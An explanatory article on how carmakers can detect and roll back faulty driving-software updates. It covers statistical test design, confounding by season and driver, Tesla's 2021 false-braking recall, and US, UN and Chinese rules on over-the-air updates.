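Rollback, or returning to the old version, is harder in a car than on a website. *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (Liu, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that researchers at Volvo Cars helped develop. Each function has a tested set of settings stored in the car and an empty set that can receive values from a server. When the driver starts the car, it sends its identification number to the server, which checks whether the car is in the experiment and in which group. Cars in the test group receive the new settings. When the experiment ends, these cars automatically return to the stored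 settings, which also serve as a fallback in critical situations.

One carmaker used this method for an energy management function in 50 company cars over 18 months. Changing that software in the usual way, through suppliers, took between three months and a year. But the method can only adjust a function already in the car, and a server is too slow for functions that have to respond within milliseconds. For such functions, Liu and colleagues suggest storing both sets of values in the car and using the server only to switch between them.

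A driving network could use the same arrangement, but the car would need room for two complete sets of weights, which an older computer may not have. Engineers would also have to restore all the parts that depend on each other. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a driving policy failed with a perception network it had not been trained with, which suggests that rolling back only one part could be worse than leaving the update in place.

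### How far the cars have to drive

Suppose the old version brakes needlessly 1.0 times per 1,000 km and the new one 1.3 times. The distance that each version has to cover to reveal the difference is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²*

*λ₁* and *λ₂* are the two rates per 1,000 km, and *n* is in thousands of kilometres. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The formula gives *n* = 7.84 × 2.3 / 0.09, or about 200,000 km for each version. Over that distance, engineers would expect 200 events with the old version and 260 with the new one. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 21 events, so the test will usually detect a gap of 60.

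The distance depends strongly on how large the rise is and how rare the event is:

| Rise in the rate | Starting from 1 per 1,000 km | Starting from 1 per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24,000 km | 24 million km |
| 30% | 200,000 km | 200 million km |
| 10% | 1.6 million km | 1.6 billion km |

A test fleet is practical only for the common event in the left-hand column. *Size matters?* (Liu, Mattos and colleagues, 2021) describes a fleet of 28 cars, leased to a carmaker's employees, that drove 205,000 km in twenty weeks. With one such fleet running each software version, a carmaker could detect the 30% rise in the common event in about twenty weeks, but would need roughly 375 years for the rare event.

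Customers' cars cover these distances much faster. Tesla reports that its owners drove nearly 2 billion miles (3.2 billion km) with FSD in 2025, or about 8.8 million km a day. If Tesla split that driving evenly between two versions, each would cover 200,000 km in about an hour and 200 million km in about a month and a half. A month and a half is too long if the next update is due sooner.

#### Cars that keep meeting the same shadow

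The formula assumes that every kilometre carries the same risk, but one car may pass a troublesome bridge twice a day while another never passes it. Suppose the rates vary between cars with a standard deviation of half the average, and each car drives 7,300 km, as in the 28-car fleet. Each version then needs about 86 cars instead of 27. Spreading the driving over more cars largely solves the problem. If each car drives 200 km, the total distance has to rise by only about 6%.

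Sorting the data by condition can greatly reduce the driving needed to detect a new fault. Suppose the new version brakes 30% more often in tree shade and no more often elsewhere, and shade makes up 10% of the distance. If the old version braked at the same rate everywhere, the overall rate rises by only 3%, and detecting that rise takes nearly 18 million km per version. If engineers can identify the shaded stretches and compare only those, they need 200,000 km of shade per version, which takes 2 million km of driving.

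#### Checking the results every day

Engineers will want to stop before the full distance has been driven if the new version is clearly worse. But if they run an ordinary 5% significance test ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes the sequential tests Netflix has used to deal with this problem. These tests keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level even if engineers check the results continuously, so software can stop a release automatically.

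A simple version for cars compares two equally large groups, one on each software version, that drive the same distance. A running score starts at 1. Each needless braking by the new version multiplies it by 1.13, and each one by the old version multiplies it by 0.87. Each factor is the probability that a needless braking comes from that version if the new one brakes needlessly 30% more often, divided by the probability if both do so equally often. The maker stops the release if the score reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

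If the new version's true rate of needless braking is 30% higher, this rule stops the release after about 150,000 km per version on average, although by chance it can take much longer. If the rate has tripled, it takes only about 13,000 km. The rule therefore works best for large faults, which a maker most needs to catch early.

### Separating the update from everything else

Even with a large sample, comparing two versions can mislead if they drive under different conditions. Season is the most obvious difference for a camera system. At a latitude of 40 degrees, the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon for about a quarter of the daylight in late June and more than half of it in late December. A version released in early winter is therefore exposed to more long shadows and glare than a predecessor that was driven in summer.

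This can make a better version look worse, as in the following example:

| | Old version, summer | New version, winter |
|---|---|---|
| Needless braking per 1,000 km, high sun | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Needless braking per 1,000 km, low sun | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Share of driving in low sun | 20% | 50% |
| Needless braking per 1,000 km, overall | 1.0 | 1.58 |

The new version's failure rate is 10% lower in both kinds of light, but its overall rate is 58% higher because the two versions were used in different mixes of light. Engineers can correct for this by applying the same mix to both versions. With the summer mix, the new version's rate would be 0.9.

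The first drivers to receive an update may also differ from later users, which can skew the number of errors observed. In 2021 Tesla chose its FSD test drivers partly by a safety score based on their driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms*. Careful drivers may hide errors by taking over sooner, while enthusiasts may produce more errors by seeking out difficult roads. It is hard to predict which effect is larger.

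Cars also differ in hardware, and a maker may send a compressed network to older ones, so engineers should compare versions only among cars with the same computer and cameras. Publicity mainly affects what people report, as the surge in complaints around NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking suggests. It affects recorded brake and accelerator data less, though drivers who have read about a fault may press the accelerator sooner.

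#### Why carmakers don't always randomise

Randomly assigning cars to get the new version or keep the old one balances all these differences at once, because both groups then have, on average, the same mix of roads, drivers, hardware and weather. Liu, Mattos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation* why carmakers often can't or won't do this. There may be too few cars of the right type, the software may control something safety-critical, and owners may not have agreed to take part.

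The safety objection is weaker if the maker plans to send the update to everyone anyway, since some cars have to get it first. The maker could sensibly start with employees and trained drivers, who can catch large faults, and then send the update to a random group of customers in order to measure smaller ones.

When randomisation is impossible, engineers can compare updated cars with similar cars that still run the old software. In one of the Volvo Cars studies, 38 cars leased to employees received new energy management software while 1,100 customer cars kept the old version. The researchers used 14 characteristics, including trip length, speed and outside temperature, to estimate each car's probability of being in the updated group. They then paired each updated car with an old-version car that had a similar probability.

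The matched groups were much more alike. The new software appeared to cut fuel consumption, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.024 with one matching method and by 0.036 with another. But the cars varied enough that the standard error of either figure is about 0.03 by a rough calculation, so the saving could be due to chance. Matching also can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as how closely the employees watched the road.

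A second study shows how to handle the season. The researchers followed cars with new battery software and cars with the old software over the same period and compared the changes:

*effect = (change in the updated cars) − (change in the other cars)*

As the weather turned colder, average energy use, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.019 both in the updated cars (from 0.257 to 0.276) and in the cars with the old software (from 0.277 to 0.296). The estimated effect of the update, before adjusting for other differences, is therefore zero. An engineer who looked only at the updated cars might have concluded that the update had made them less efficient.

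This method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the update. That assumption could be wrong for shadows if the updated cars were mostly in the north, where the winter sun is lower.

The 28-car study combined randomisation with matching. A computer split the fleet at random 1,000 times, and the researchers kept the split in which the two groups of 14 were most alike on six measures of how people used the cars. The drivers didn't know the details of the experiment. Compared with a before-and-after test on the same cars, the matched comparison reduced the standard deviation of measured energy use by about 38%.

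That was enough for energy use, which a car can measure on every trip. The trial lasted two weeks, and in that time 14 cars would drive about 10,000 km at the fleet's usual pace. If needless braking happened once per 1,000 km, each group would have about ten events, far too few to detect a 30% rise without more driving, however well the groups were matched.

### Recall 21V-846

Tesla's October 2021 fault is a well-documented case of a maker finding and withdrawing a bad update within days. The release, numbered 2021.36.5.2, went to owners in the early-access programme for FSD. Claims Journal (2021) identifies the FSD version as 10.3. Tesla described the events in its original *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) and in an amended version that December:

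| Date in 2021 | What Tesla did |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23 October, late | Released 2021.36.5.2 |
| Sunday 24 October | Received the first owner reports in the morning, began withdrawing the release within hours, and had found the cause and written a correction by evening |
| Monday 25 October | Finished overnight testing and began sending out 2021.36.5.3 |
| Tuesday 26 October | Decided to recall the cars |
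| Friday 29 October | Filed the recall for 11,704 cars, of which all but 17 had the correction |
| 12 November | Had corrected every affected car |
| 22 December | Raised the number of cars to 11,728 |

One of the two chips in the car's computer could go into a low-power sleep while the car was parked in Sentry Mode, which watches its surroundings, or Summon Standby Mode, in which the car waits for its owner to call it. With the new release, communication between the chips could fail when the car woke up. The video networks on the affected chip then ran irregularly and could output negative speeds for other vehicles.

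A wrong speed estimate can trigger emergency braking even if the car has located the other vehicle correctly. Suppose two cars are driving 40 metres apart, both at 100 km/h, so the gap stays constant. If the rear car's software wrongly estimates the front car's speed as −20 km/h, meaning it is moving backwards, it will calculate that the cars are approaching each other at 120 km/h and will collide in 1.2 seconds. Hard braking would be the right response if that were true. Tesla did not publish the false speeds its software produced.

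#### Why tests before release could miss it

The fault appeared only after the car went to sleep, woke up and then encountered other vehicles. A replay test normally starts with both chips already running, and a computer in a test laboratory may never go to sleep. Even a test drive would miss the fault if installing the update restarted the computer and the engineer set off immediately afterwards.

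Tesla could reproduce the fault reliably by Sunday evening, so it wasn't hard to trigger once engineers knew what to look for. An easy precaution would be to repeat one short drive from every state the car can start in, including each standby mode, and check that the networks produce their outputs on time.

Makers rarely have time to rerun every test for every update, which raises the risk of missing a new fault. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examined five updates to cruise control and lane-keeping software and looked for ways to choose the tests most likely to expose failures. For one lane-keeping update, 33 of 91 tests exposed a failure, but for another only 7 did. Engineers who picked ten of the 91 tests at random for the second update would have had a 43% chance of missing the problem.

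#### How well the withdrawal worked

The early-access group acted as a first stage of the release and kept the fault out of the rest of Tesla's fleet. The 39 owner reports were about one for every 300 cars in the group. A smaller first stage might have missed the fault. With 1% of these cars, or 117, the chance of at least one report in the same two days would have been about a third, compared with 98% if the first stage had included 10% of them. Automatic counts of emergency braking should reveal such a fault sooner than owner reports, because they don't depend on owners reporting it.

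To withdraw the update, Tesla cancelled pending installations and, in affected cars, switched off AEB and collision warnings, restored an older version, or both. Its filings don't give the number of cars that received each measure. According to the Los Angeles Times, owners wrote on Twitter that Tesla hadn't told them the features were off and that they found out from the car's menu. A driver who doesn't know that AEB is off can't allow for it. Restoring the older version is better where possible, because it stops the false braking and keeps the protection.

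### Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving

Tesla's *Article 39* page, which supports its European application, is a dashboard that compares safety statistics for FSD and manual driving in Teslas. For cars with active safety features such as AEB, Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile on non-highway roads with FSD than with manual driving.

Even if these figures are right, they don't compare a new version with the last one. Suppose FSD's collision rate is 60% below that of manual driving and an update then raises it by 30%. The rate would still be 48% below that of manual driving, so the dashboard would still look favourable after a serious regression. The figures also measure the software and its supervising driver together. If a new version makes more errors but drivers catch most of them, the collision rate may hardly change.

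Tesla's claim of year-over-year improvement on non-highway roads is the closest the collision figures come to comparing software versions. But much else can change from one year to the next, including the cars' hardware, who uses FSD and where they use it. A fault corrected after two weeks would also have little effect on an annual average.

Tesla reports 74–84% fewer AEB activations with FSD than in manual driving. This figure is of little use for finding needless slowdowns, because FSD can slow the car without AEB, as in the complaints that NHTSA investigated. It could even be misleading, because AEB activations may fall if a new version slows down earlier and more often for things that aren't there.

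Tesla warns readers not to treat the comparisons as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Drivers choose when to use FSD, which biases the comparisons. Tesla removes part of this bias by sorting the data by road type, but some remains because it can't also sort by weather or lighting.

In Tesla's smaller European tests, its engineering fleet drove over 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) in eight countries with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD. The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as one per 425,000 km at the 95% confidence level. Trained drivers supervised those cars, so the result is weak evidence of how customers would fare.

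Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities would be a better starting point for comparing versions. They include over 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks, and Tesla sorts the results by weather and time of day. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77. If Tesla ran the old and new versions on the same routes in the same light and published the failures from both, outsiders could see whether an update had introduced new failures.

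### What outsiders can see and require

Owners usually notice a new fault first, and in the US they can report it to NHTSA as well as to the carmaker. These reports depend on owners being free to speak. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla once required FSD test drivers to sign nondisclosure agreements, and that NHTSA called this "unacceptable" because the agency relies on customers' accounts to monitor safety.

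#### Crash reports in the United States

Makers also have to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers crashes in which an automated system was on during the impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For driver-assistance systems, the maker must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, the order also covers crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed and many that caused only property damage.

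The order counts a car as involved if its braking contributed to another vehicle's crash, even if nothing hit the car itself. The reports should therefore include a needless stop that causes a serious collision between two vehicles behind, but they won't include one that causes no crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near-misses because of the extra work for companies.

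The public reports are also badly suited to comparing software versions. Makers may ask NHTSA to keep the automated system's version and the crash description confidential, so outsiders may be unable to link a crash to an update. The reports also omit total mileage, and NHTSA acknowledges that it did not design them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can demand versions and mileage in a follow-up investigation, but by then it already suspects a fault. In May 2026 it kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation.

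#### When an update counts as a recall

A US carmaker can't avoid a recall by fixing a safety defect over the air. NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla of this in a letter of 12 October 2021, after the company improved Autopilot's detection of emergency vehicles without filing a recall. A carmaker must notify the agency within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. According to the letter, as quoted in Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*, this applies to any update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety".

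Tesla released the faulty software version 2021.36.5.2 eleven days after that letter and filed the recall three working days after deciding on it. The public knows about the chips, the sleep state and the false speeds because of that filing.

The duty applies only to defects that pose an unreasonable risk. In 2022, Tesla released updates to reduce unexpected braking, and NHTSA closed its investigation of the problem without requiring any action. A manufacturer can therefore introduce a nuisance fault in one update and remove it in the next without giving the public a comparable account of either change.

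#### UN rules and China

UN Regulation 156 applies in the European Union and many other places, but not in the United States. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified process for managing software updates before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The process must identify which cars an update is for, check whether the update affects safety or anything the authorities have already approved, and keep records the authorities can inspect. If an installation fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

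This protects against an update that doesn't install properly, but not against one that installs correctly and then makes the car brake for more shadows. The regulation sets no limit on new perception errors, and a maker could follow the required process and still miss them if its own tests were weak. The records could still help an authority establish what changed and when.

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules on over-the-air updates, which manufacturers must register with the authorities. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. Registration gives the authorities a record of each change before it reaches the road. To judge whether camera perception is worse in the new version than in the old one, they would also need error rates for both versions from comparable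 driving.
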